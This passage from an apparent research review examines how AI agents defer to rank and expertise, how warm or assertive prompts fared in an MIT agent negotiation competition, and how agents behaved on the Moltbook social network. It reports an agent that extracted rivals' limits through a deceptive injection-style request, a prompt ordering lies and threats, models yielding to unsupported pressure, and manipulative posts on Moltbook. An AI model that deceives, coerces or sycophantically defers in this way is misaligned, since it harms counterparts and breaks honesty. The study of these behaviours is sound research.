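Kumar and Chopra also removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement. In Qwen3.5, this cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the pattern associated with users mainly reduced agreement with users. Deference in these models therefore takes more than one form, and a model could also process an expert's opinion and a boss's order differently.

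Deferring to a partner labelled "expert" is different from recognising skill. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of models consistently fail to make good use of their real experts.

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of title. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One represented the general public, and the other had a title based on expertise (such as specialist), personal respect (such as mentor) or formal position (such as judge). On one set of texts, GPT-4o's public agent moved more than 7 percentage points toward experts and respected figures, but less than 3 points toward holders of formal positions. This suggests that knowledge and respect influence GPT-4o more than formal position does. In DeepSeek R1, however, the three kinds of title had similar effects. The categories also overlap,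 since "supervisor" counted as a title based on respect.

Choi and colleagues also found that having a title made a speaker firmer, much as the "senior" label did for GPT-4.1 nano. They changed only the second speaker's title in an otherwise identical conversation. In GPT-4o, an untitled second speaker initially agreed with the first speaker 91% of the time, while a titled one agreed only 54 to 74% of the time on the same set of texts.

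High rank doesn't always make a model independent, though. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents played the chairs of an academic conference and decided whether to accept 118 papers. For each paper, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review supported it. Claude Opus 5 sided with the vague majority in 20% of decisions and GLM-5.3 in 71%. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the real decision just as often when it read only the paper, so the majority doesn't seem to have swayed it. GLM-5.3 sided with the majority 47 percentage points more often than its own reading of the papers would explain.

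Models also defer to people who have no authority over them. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), models acted as auditors and estimated, for example, how much a company should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving any evidence. The models gave way to their boss, a colleague of equal rank, and a reviewer from another firm, but most of them resisted the client's finance chief. This differs from a classic experiment that Wang cites, in which human auditors gave way to superiors but not reliably to peers.

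When the boss or the client also hinted at a career benefit, the models revised their estimates less and called the offer a threat to their independence. This is the opposite of what might be expected when a boss controls rewards. But a language model has no career to advance, so this isn't a good test of how it responds to rewards it can use.

Punishment had a clearer effect in games run by Seyedin and colleagues. Grok, a model from xAI, cooperated 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time once a manager could punish it. This resembles submission to dominance, but a program that only calculated its payoffs might do the same.

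Many of the models in these experiments are small or superseded, including both models Barkett tested and most of those Vijjini and colleagues tested. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's strongest models treat rank.

### How to separate the expert from the boss

Some researchers have tried to test authority and expertise separately. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compares a chief executive with an intern in one test and a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog in another. But a chief executive probably has more knowledge than an intern as well as more power. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a better way to isolate authority, which is to keep everyone's role and prompt the same and change only whether a manager can send work back.

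A fuller experiment could vary knowledge and power independently. Suppose an agent forecasts that a delivery will take 10 hours, and its partner says 14 without giving a reason. The partner has a record of either good or poor forecasts, and either can or cannot cut the agent's computing budget. The prompt doesn't say whose opinion should win. The agent then writes a report that the partner will read and makes a separate forecast that the partner will never see, which the researchers score for accuracy. For each, they calculate:

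shift = (new forecast − first forecast) ÷ (partner's forecast − first forecast)

If the agent's report says 13 hours, its shift is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Here is one imaginary set of results:

| Partner | Shift in the report | Shift in the private forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Poor record, no power | 10% | 10% |
| Good record, no power | 60% | 60% |
| Poor record, can cut the budget | 60% | 10% |
| Good record, can cut the budget | 80% | 60% |

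In this example, the expert changes both the agent's private forecast and the one it reports. The boss with a poor record changes only the reported forecast, as we would expect if the agent were giving in to a threat.

The agent might also be deferring to the partner's role. To check, the researchers could call the partner "manager" but give it no control over the budget. If the report shifts just as much, the title is enough to cause the shift without the threat. They could then tell the agent that the manager has no say over forecasts. If the shift disappears, the agent was probably treating the manager's opinion as an instruction.

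A private shift toward the expert could still be a sensible use of evidence. To check, the researchers could tell the agent that a partner who is good at delivery forecasts is no better than average at an unrelated task, such as judging the age of a painting, and then ask it about that task. If the agent still favours the partner, its deference goes beyond the evidence. People's prestige carries over in this way to subjects they know little about. Barkett suggests that models lack this spillover, but the credentials in the film review experiment were for the same task the models were doing, so the experiment could not have shown any.

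## Assertiveness and warmth in negotiations between AI agents

In the experiments on titles, researchers told each model who outranked whom. Agents in a negotiation don't need titles, because each has something the other wants and can refuse to trade. An agent that pushes too hard may end up with no deal. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

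Negotiation researchers often describe bargaining styles by warmth and assertiveness, the two axes of the interpersonal circumplex. They usually call assertiveness "dominance".

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their prompts. The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

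In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, the terms of a job and the terms of a rental. In each of these three scenarios, each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations. The first version of the paper reported about 120,000 negotiations, roughly the total for the three final scenarios. The newer total of 180,098 also includes the 64,262 negotiations over the table.

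In the chair negotiation, a better price for one side was a worse price for the other. The seller could return the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. At a price of $90, the seller gained $50 and the buyer gained $30. If they didn't agree, neither gained anything.

The job and rental contracts covered several issues, so both sides could benefit from trading concessions. A tenant might accept a higher rent in return for an earlier move-in date. Agents earned points for the terms they got, or 500 points if they reached no deal.

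To measure style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for assertiveness. Their instructions described assertiveness as firm or forceful conduct, such as making a strong opening offer or using a good alternative as leverage. One researcher also rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed fairly well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for assertiveness, where 1 is perfect agreement).

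They then estimated how the two scores were related to each outcome:

outcome = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × warmth + *b*<sub>2</sub> × assertiveness + error

Here *b*<sub>1</sub> is the expected difference in outcome between two equally assertive prompts that are one point apart in warmth, and *b*<sub>2</sub> is the expected difference between two equally warm prompts that are one point apart in assertiveness. Since a negotiation either ends in a deal or doesn't, the formula for deals predicts ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a deal.

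### Why warm agents earned more

The table below shows what these estimates imply for a prompt that scores 50 points higher on one scale and the same on the other. A dash means the researchers found no reliable difference.

| Outcome | 50 points warmer | 50 points more assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Table: gain per negotiation | +$6 | – |
| Table: gain per deal | −$6 | – |
| Chair: gain per negotiation | +$3 | +$3 |
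| Chair: gain per deal | – | +$4 |
| Job: points per negotiation | +112 | – |
| Job: points per deal | −33 | +28 |
| Rental: points per negotiation | +226 | – |
| Rental: points per deal | −90 | – |

Warmer agents earned more per negotiation in all four scenarios because they reached more deals, although their deals had worse terms in three of the scenarios. When negotiating over a chair, agents agreed on a price 68% of the time on average, and 50 extra points of warmth would raise that to about 78%. The 78% is rough because the published estimate is rounded to 0.01.

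More assertive agents got better terms in the negotiations over the chair and the job, but they earned reliably more per negotiation only for the chair, where price was the only issue.

Each 50-point increase in warmth also raised the total value the two sides created, by about 10% in the job negotiation and 14% in the rental negotiation. This too came from reaching more deals. When agents agreed, warmth made no reliable difference to the total, and assertiveness lowered it by less than 1%.

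The results for satisfaction are similar. After each negotiation, the agents rated how fair it was and how satisfied they were with the result, the process and the relationship. Agents gave higher ratings on average when their counterpart was warmer. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, 50 points of warmth raised the rating by at most 0.02, compared with typical ratings of around 5.6. The ratings apparently depended much more on reaching a deal than on the other side's warmth.

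These ratings came from a language model, so they may not match what people would feel. To check, the researchers had a model read transcripts of people's negotiations and guess the ratings each person had given. The guesses had a moderately strong correlation with the real ratings (.58).

In the transcripts, warm agents thanked their counterparts more often, asked more questions and used more positive language, which may help explain how they kept the other side talking. Agents with more assertive prompts expressed thanks less often, and their negotiations ran about two messages longer for each additional 50 points of assertiveness. These agents also used slightly more hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think", which people usually associate with unassertive speakers. An assertive prompt evidently doesn't always make an agent sound domineering.

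These results have several limitations. Warmth and assertiveness together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. The researchers also didn't assign the styles, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. One entrant's entire prompt told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and assertiveness, so its poor results would make cold agents in general look worse.

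GPT-4o-mini was also a weak negotiator. In one example, a seller asked $100 for the chair, and the buyer suggested a price closer to the store's $120. A stronger model might be less affected by a seller's manner, or better at detecting when a friendly seller is overcharging.

### When a bigger share is worth less

An invented example shows how an agent can win bigger shares and still earn less. Suppose each deal is worth 100 points in total. A warm agent closes 90% of its deals and gets 48 points from each, while an assertive agent closes 65% and gets 58. If failing to agree is worth nothing, their averages are:

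Warm: 0.90 × 48 = 43.2

Assertive: 0.65 × 58 = 37.7

The assertive agent would have to close about 74.5% of its deals to match the warm one, since 43.2 ÷ 58 is about 0.745.

The comparison changes if the agents have something to fall back on. Suppose the shares and deal rates stay the same, but an agent that reaches no deal gets a fixed number of points elsewhere:

| Points without a deal | Warm agent's average | Assertive agent's average |
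|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 37.7 |
| 22 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| 30 | 46.2 | 48.2 |

An agent with a good alternative loses less when a negotiation fails, so it risks less by pushing harder. The alternative in the competition was poor: an agent without a deal got 500 points, while a deal on the job contract was worth about 4,300 to the two sides together. That is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100 in the example, and with an alternative that low, the warm agent would earn more. Warmth might have helped less if the agents had had better alternatives.

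### Ruthless agents and friendly ones

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh writes that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win. The most extreme agent, "The Art of the Deal", scored 100 for assertiveness and 0 for warmth. Its prompt included instructions to lie, issue ultimatums and threats, and make opponents fear that it would walk away. These tactics go beyond assertiveness and are attempts at dominance.

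Assertive agents often failed to reach deals because the other agents could leave. In one negotiation, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was selling a chair that the store would buy for only $40. It turned down $120 and insisted on $140, giving up a gain of $80. The buyer then left and chose the store's $120 chair. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", so it also struggled to claim value.

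"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for assertiveness. It was prompted to build rapport above all, but also to open with an extreme offer, hide its own alternative to a deal and use whatever the other side revealed. In one negotiation, it asked about the buyer's plans for a chair and praised them, then sold the chair with a small cushion for $126, though the buyer could have paid $120 at the store. It reached many deals, got good terms and left its counterparts satisfied.

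A lack of warmth was most reliably associated with failed negotiations. Walsh writes that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. That was true of "The Art of the Deal", but the main estimates show no reliable relation between assertiveness and deals in any of the four scenarios. In a further check that included both sides' scores, an assertive counterpart made a deal less likely in the table scenario but not in the other three.

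The assertiveness scale can't show whether threats work, because a prompt could score high for requesting a firm price, intimidation or both. "The Art of the Deal" and "Therapist 2.0" both scored high, but only the first included an instruction to make threats.

The competition also gave agents little chance to gain prestige. They met without any record of earlier dealings, so none could become known for good judgement or fair treatment. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had a prompt that told it to work out its goals, limits and possible concessions before making an offer, and to keep these notes hidden. It came first in points and second in counterpart satisfaction, but its counterparts couldn't know how well it had done elsewhere, so they couldn't defer to it on that basis.

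Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", tricked its counterparts by asking them to list their planned offers, including their best and final one, and assuring them that it wouldn't see the answers. Some complied. One buyer revealed that it would pay $120 for the chair, and the agent immediately accepted that price. The agent ranked second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. It used deception rather than dominance or prestige, because the buyer didn't act out of fear of the agent or respect for its skill.

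### Partners who cannot leave

Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has far more power. An agent with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even with a counterpart that treats it badly.

In the invented example, suppose the assertive agent's partners have no one else to negotiate with, so it closes 85% of its deals instead of 65%. It now averages 0.85 × 58 = 49.3 points. A warm agent that gets 48 points per deal couldn't match this even if it closed every deal.

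Research on people supports Curhan's caveat. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which negotiators won concessions by expressing anger, but only from people with poor alternatives to a deal.

The same words can therefore be harmless in one negotiation and coercive in another. A buyer who can go to a store instead loses little by walking away when a seller says "take it or leave it." A hospital that needs a spare part today, and can get it from only one supplier, may give in to the same words out of fear. The agents behind the MIT results all had alternatives, so the results are a poor guide to negotiations where one agent controls something another can't do without.

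### How models bargain without a persona

The competition shows which styles succeeded, but not which style a language model adopts by default, because people wrote the prompts. The researchers also tried to suppress the model's own habits by starting every agent's instructions with "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and telling it to take its whole strategy and persona from the entrant's advice. In early tests, agents followed the entrants' prompts much more closely with this introduction than without it.

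Among 157 entrants who wrote prompts for both rounds, the second prompt was on average less warm and more assertive than the first. The average style in the final round thus reflects what people expected to work in a contest.

NegotiationArena, which Bianchi and colleagues released in 2024, is an early set of tests in which models haggle over a price, divide a sum of money and swap resources. Its best-known result is that a model could raise its payoff by about 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. This tactic relies on pity rather than threats or skill, so it is neither dominance nor prestige. The model was also prompted to use it, so the result isn't evidence about default behaviour.

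In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) used the original NegotiationArena prompts to test six models available in late 2025. In one game, an item cost the seller 40 units of an imaginary currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games as a seller and 120 as a buyer, against all six models, including itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. The paper calls this pattern "strategic dominance", but the term means only that some models consistently earned more than others, which a model can do by bargaining well, without intimidating its opponents.

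Much of the difference seems to come from opening offers. When two copies of a model negotiated, the first proposal correlated strongly with the final price (about .78 for Claude and .91 for Gemini). Opening offers also clustered at a few round numbers. The sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40, but the models very often opened at 50.

This habit may explain another of the findings. When Ríos and colleagues widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, sellers did better at small gaps and buyers did better at large ones. The advantage switched at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Here is an invented case in which the item costs the seller 25 and the price is always 50:

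| Value to the buyer | Gap | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 95 | 70 | 25 | 45 |

The seller looks tough in the first row and generous in the last, though it asks for the same price each time. A model's share of the gains is therefore a poor measure of how assertive it is, since the model may simply default to a particular price.

#### Comparisons with people

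If models had learned to bargain as people do, they should push harder when they have a better alternative to the deal and more time. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with four language models and tests the models in six situations where the buyer and seller have equal or unequal power. In some, the buyer or seller has a strong alternative and little time pressure, while in others one or both have a weak alternative and must hurry.

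People adapted smoothly to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted, while the models mostly opened with extreme offers whatever their bargaining power. Even when sellers were in a weak position, they asked for very high prices, and the GPT-4.1 models asked for about $235,000. The models also tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, the opposite of what their position called for. Only GPT-4.1 nano clearly held firmer when it had the advantage, with a rigidity score of 0.71 when it was strong and 0.54 when it was weak.

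In this experiment, most of the models opened with an extreme offer, gave reasons for their price and then made gradual concessions. These tactics are assertive and resemble how many people haggle. Unlike people, though, the models didn't vary their tactics depending on how much power they had.

Other research found more similarity between models and people. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Chen and Huang had people acting as retailers bargain with language models acting as suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns seen between two people, but they behaved consistently only when the researchers told them the minimum profit to accept. People usually have some idea of when a deal is too poor to take, but these models apparently needed to be given that limit.

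Poor adaptation may also be a weakness of older or less carefully designed agents. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* describes agents built in 2026 that outperformed trained business students from Yale. However, an agent could beat people without bargaining like them, by calculating offers more accurately and using neither threats nor respect.

The agents in these studies all had the task of getting a good price. That alone could explain why they pressed for one, so their behaviour can't show whether a model cares about rank for its own sake.

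### Setting warmth and assertiveness on a scale

The MIT researchers could only compare the prompts that people happened to submit. Vaccaro and Curhan propose a more controlled method they call personality engineering. Researchers would give an agent a target for each trait, such as 50 out of 100 for both warmth and assertiveness, and change one number at a time. They would then check the agent's messages and have people rate its conduct to confirm that it behaved as intended.

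Using AI agents would allow experiments that are very hard to do with people. Few people can stay both very warm and very assertive throughout an argument, and most react when someone is rude to them. An agent can keep to its assigned style more easily, and it can start each negotiation with no memory of the last.

Suppose researchers use five levels of warmth and five of assertiveness, which makes 25 styles. Pairing every buyer style with every seller style gives 625 combinations. Testing each combination with the buyer in a strong, equal or weak position gives 1,875 conditions, and running each condition 100 times takes 187,500 negotiations, only slightly more than the MIT competition ran.

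Such an experiment could test Curhan's caveat by checking whether the advantage of warmth shrinks when the other side can't leave. It could also test an old idea from personality research, that warmth invites warmth while assertiveness invites submission. If that holds for agents, an assertive agent should do well against a mild one but deadlock more often with another assertive one. Researchers could also have an agent start warm and become firmer later, to see whether the order matters.

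Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that going from 60 to 70 on the warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80, and that the same number may produce different conduct in different models. They also acknowledge that an agent that acts warm doesn't necessarily have a lasting disposition to be warm.

For questions about status, the method has a further problem, because its second scale still combines firmness with intimidation. Researchers could deal with this by sorting each message according to how it tries to influence the other side. Here are some invented messages from someone selling a chair:

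| Message | What it is |
|---|---|
| "I'm asking $110, and I won't go below $100." | Assertiveness |
| "I'd love it to go to a good home. What's your room like?" | Warmth |
| "I've restored chairs for 20 years, and these joints will last." | An appeal to expertise, which could earn prestige |
| "Pay $110 or I'll report your account for fraud." | A threat, and so an attempt at dominance |
| "I can't pay my rent unless I sell this today." | An appeal to pity |

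They would also need to record how the buyer responds. If the buyer ignores the threat, the seller has tried to use dominance and failed. The appeal to expertise is evidence of prestige only if it leads the buyer to give the seller's judgement more weight. Even then, the buyer may just be treating the seller's experience as information about the chair.

To find a model's default style, researchers could leave out the persona and tell the agent only what it is selling and what it can get elsewhere. In half of the negotiations, the buyer could get the item from a store, and in the other half, the buyer would need it that day and have no other source. A model that had learned the human pattern should threaten more often when the buyer has no other source. But a program that only calculates its payoffs should do the same, so researchers should also vary the wording, such as by describing the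 buyer as a rival in some runs and as a colleague in others.

This test would be more realistic in a market with real goods. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* bought and sold employees' belongings, each with a $100 budget. The agents first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and people later exchanged the actual goods. If a market like this ran for longer and kept a public record of each agent's dealings, agents could also become known for honest descriptions or good advice, and others could choose whom to trade with.

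## How AI agents gain standing in online communities

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a public record of how agents treat one another. It opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts and comments in topic communities, vote each other's up or down, and follow other accounts. The votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma. People may watch, but only agents are supposed to post.

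Each agent has a human owner, who usually runs it with a program called OpenClaw. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw agents regularly download a checklist from Moltbook and follow its steps, which are to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. An agent therefore visits the site because it is following instructions, whether or not it cares about rank.

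Owners can also edit a file that describes the agent's personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reproduces the default version, which includes the line "Earn trust through competence." That is close to an instruction to seek prestige, and nothing in the default file tells an agent to make others afraid.

### Karma, followers and attention

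A few accounts received most of the upvotes almost immediately. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 15,083 accounts during the site's first 12 days. The Gini coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. This concentration of upvotes would be evidence of prestige if agents voted for accounts whose skill or help they valued. It isn't evidence of dominance, because popular accounts didn't need to threaten anyone to get upvotes.

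*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that interpretation. The paper analyses 122,438 posts from about the first five days and finds a few prominent hubs in a sparse network. It suggests that technical coordination shaped this network more than conversation did. But it analyses the topics of posts separately from the network, so this doesn't establish that the most useful agents became the hubs.

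In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026), agents with more karma tended to have more followers (*r* = 0.43). The number of posts an agent had written was more weakly correlated with its number of followers (*r* = 0.25). Ting and colleagues conclude that agents follow those they trust, which would make karma a sign of prestige.

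However, their sample was only 3,050 posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected more than 108,000 agent profiles and found no relation between karma and followers (*r* = 0.001), though a few extreme accounts may have hidden a relation. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but had written only four posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues believe such scores came from outside the normal voting system. The result may also depend on when the profiles were collected, because Moltbook first told agents to be very selective about whom they followed, then relaxed this advice in late February.

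Even a real correlation between karma and followers could come from the agents' instructions. In their own experiment on Moltbook, Wilson and colleagues used a checklist to instruct 13 agents to follow any agent they had upvoted several times. A rule like this would produce the correlation even if the agents trusted no one.

In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 96% of posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got at least one comment or upvote, compared with 54% of all posts. This resembles prestige, since people also pay more attention to those whom others already admire. But provocative posts can attract attention without earning respect. Agents with negative karma averaged 63 comments per post, far more than most.

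### How luck can make an account famous

Steep inequality can arise among agents that are all equally good. The process is called preferential attachment: those who already have more votes are more likely to get the next one. Suppose an agent's chance of getting the next upvote is proportional to

votes so far + *a*

where *a* stands for how visible the agent is before anyone has voted for it.

If two identical agents have *a* = 1, each has an even chance of getting the first vote. The agent that gets it has a 2/3 chance of getting the second vote and, if it gets that too, a 3/4 chance of getting the third. In the long run, every division of the votes is equally likely, so in 40% of cases one agent ends up with at least 80% of them. If each vote were an independent coin toss, a split that uneven would almost never happen over 100 votes.

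With a large number of identical agents, the final inequality depends on how much the first vote helps:

| Value of *a* | How much one vote raises the chance of the next | Gini coefficient after many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 101 times | 0.99 |

In the last row, identical agents become about as unequal as the accounts on Moltbook through luck alone. Moltbook's feed could work this way because it ranks posts by score, so a post with a few early votes is easier to find. Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined early collected more upvotes, though they also had more time to collect them.

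Attention is also unequal in human networks. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) reports that a small fraction of users consistently gets most of the attention on every platform it covers, and attributes this to limited attention and the way platforms make some users more visible. Prestige can also turn small leads into large ones, as it did in the dot experiment with people. We therefore can't tell from the amount of inequality whether agents respected the popular accounts or just saw them first.

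*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes a small experiment outside Moltbook on copying, which is closer to prestige than upvotes are. Groups of 9 to 25 agents interacted for about an hour. Some agents attracted more imitators before there were any rankings or visible scores, and they kept this lead. But the experiment didn't control for where agents were placed or for their order in the prompt, so others may have copied an agent simply because it came first.

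### What agents do after others approve

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for Moltbook's first month and asked whether approval made them more active. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated:

share after = posts written after the most upvoted post ÷ all the agent's posts

Feng and colleagues took a share above 50% as a sign that the agent had become more active. The typical share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with around 5 karma. They conclude that agents, especially popular ones, respond strongly to social rewards.

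But the benchmark should be below 50% for an agent with few posts. If votes have no effect and the most upvoted of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be any of them, the average share of posts that come after it is (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*. That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 40% with five and 45% with ten. Unpopular agents may have low shares only because they wrote few posts.

The 60% among popular agents is higher than this calculation predicts, so approval may have encouraged them. Another possible reason is that attention was easier to get in the first days. In the week after 5 February, as the number of posts grew rapidly, the proportion that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. So an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one, and most of its other posts would come later. An owner who noticed a success might also have told the agent to post more.

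If agents seek admiration, they should also write more of what earns it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using data from the site's first 12 days. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and compared the three highest-scoring posts in each with the three lowest. The agent's next ten posts moved no closer to the high-scoring ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it, either.

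Approval may therefore have affected how much agents posted, but there is no sign that they learned from it what to post. Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most popular post. But agents generally strayed further over time, so popularity may not have been the cause.

### Hostility, spam and complaints

Feng and colleagues found a much lower rate of personal conflict in agents' comments on Moltbook than in people's comments on Reddit. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to disengage rather than escalate.

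The silence may have little to do with hostility, though, because no comment received a reply in 86% of the discussions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined. Hostility also spread to some extent, since 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts.

Some agents may have attempted dominance. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort about 2.5 million posts and comments, and it labelled 17% of them manipulative. This category includes appeals to fear and demands for obedience, but also excessive flattery and hostility toward humans, so we can't tell from this figure how many were threats.

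Ten accounts wrote about a fifth of the toxic, manipulative or malicious material. They received 80,291 upvotes, but only because they wrote so much. Based on the published figures, they averaged about 0.3 upvotes per post or comment, compared with about 0.9 for authors in general. Part of that gap may be because comments get fewer votes than posts.

Votes are also a poor way to detect dominance, since an agent might comply with a threat without upvoting the agent that made it. An agent on Moltbook controls very little that another agent needs. It can insult or downvote others, but it usually can't withhold a file or cut a budget. This may be why there is no clear evidence of dominance, so we can't infer that the same agents would avoid threats elsewhere.

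Agents objected to spam. Posts that created units of a cryptocurrency token made up 57% of all posts in the month that Feng and colleagues studied, including more than 356,000 on 9 February alone. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing this activity, 305 of which complained. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations."

This is evidence that agents can state and defend a norm. It looks a little like the early stage of leveling, but these agents were complaining about clutter, not a bully. They also rarely punished anyone. Across the site, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and about 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes were about 0.6% of all votes. On Reddit, they typically make up 10 to 20%.

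### Whether leaders last

A person has prestige when others recognise them and keep returning to them. To look for such leaders on Moltbook, Li and colleagues mapped who commented on whose posts each day and scored the agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from accounts that receive attention themselves. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and the group changed from day to day.

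The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 got comments, and only five of those got comments that named an account or post. Most of the names were invalid or inconsistent. One post got valid recommendations, but they differed. An account could therefore have a huge number of upvotes without other agents recognizing it as a leader.

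These data end on 8 February, so leaders could have emerged later. But most agents didn't stay long enough to build a reputation. The typical account in the study by Price and colleagues was active for 2.48 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times by 9 March had already stopped by then.

Agents also seldom had two-way relationships. When one agent responded to another, the second responded back in only about 3% of pairs, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Low reciprocity alone doesn't rule out prestige, since famous people rarely answer their admirers. But the agents' brief, one-way contact gives them little chance to learn whose advice is good.

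By spring, a smaller group was producing most of the content. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, found that 3,479 authors wrote about 202,000 posts over 15 days in April and May, and that the most active tenth wrote 78% of them. They looked for posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what rights agents should have or who threatens them. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the main analysis made such claims, and two of those 26 wrote 44% of the posts containing them. These posts are about the standing of AI agents in society, so they aren't evidence that an agent wants to outrank other agents.

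### How much was the owners' doing

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to investigate whether the agents had come up with these ideas themselves. An agent left alone checks the site on a schedule, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. An owner who tells it to post something right away breaks the rhythm. The measure is:

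irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose two agents each write five posts, with an average gap of four hours:

| | Gaps in hours | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on a schedule | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 0.18 |
| Agent with an impatient owner | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 1.30 |

Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting alone and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to measure, 27% seemed to be acting alone, 37% seemed to have human prompting, and the rest were unclear.

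Li then traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts had irregular posting patterns, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly acting without human involvement. Li concludes that people were overwhelmingly responsible for the viral stories, but the timing evidence directly supports this for only three of the six.

A 44-hour outage after a security breach allowed a further check, because every Moltbook agent then needed its owner's help to sign in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners.

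Irregular timing can also come from a program. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing. Yet about a quarter of the gaps between their actions were shorter than one second, which is too fast for a person typing instructions. These accounts were probably running scripts that acted in bursts. A person may have written the scripts, but writing a script is different from telling an agent what to say in each post.

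Li also describes more organised manipulation, in which four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the study, often 12 seconds apart. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Some owners were promoting cryptocurrency, which gave them a financial reason to make their agents conspicuous.

Even an agent that acts alone depends on what its owner has written. *When Agents Talk* (June 2026) describes agents on the site as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. Wilson and colleagues tested this by giving agents different personality files and otherwise identical settings. An agent with an argumentative personality used about 33 expressions of disagreement, such as "however" or "I disagree", per 100 sentences. The default agent used 11, so if the argumentative agent seemed domineering, its personality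 file would be the cause.

Changes to Moltbook's own instructions had large effects too. Around 1 March, the site told agents not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts fell by 48%. Until then, the checklist hadn't included looking for replies to their own posts, and 91% of authors never commented in the discussions they started. An agent that cared about its standing would presumably want to know how others had responded.

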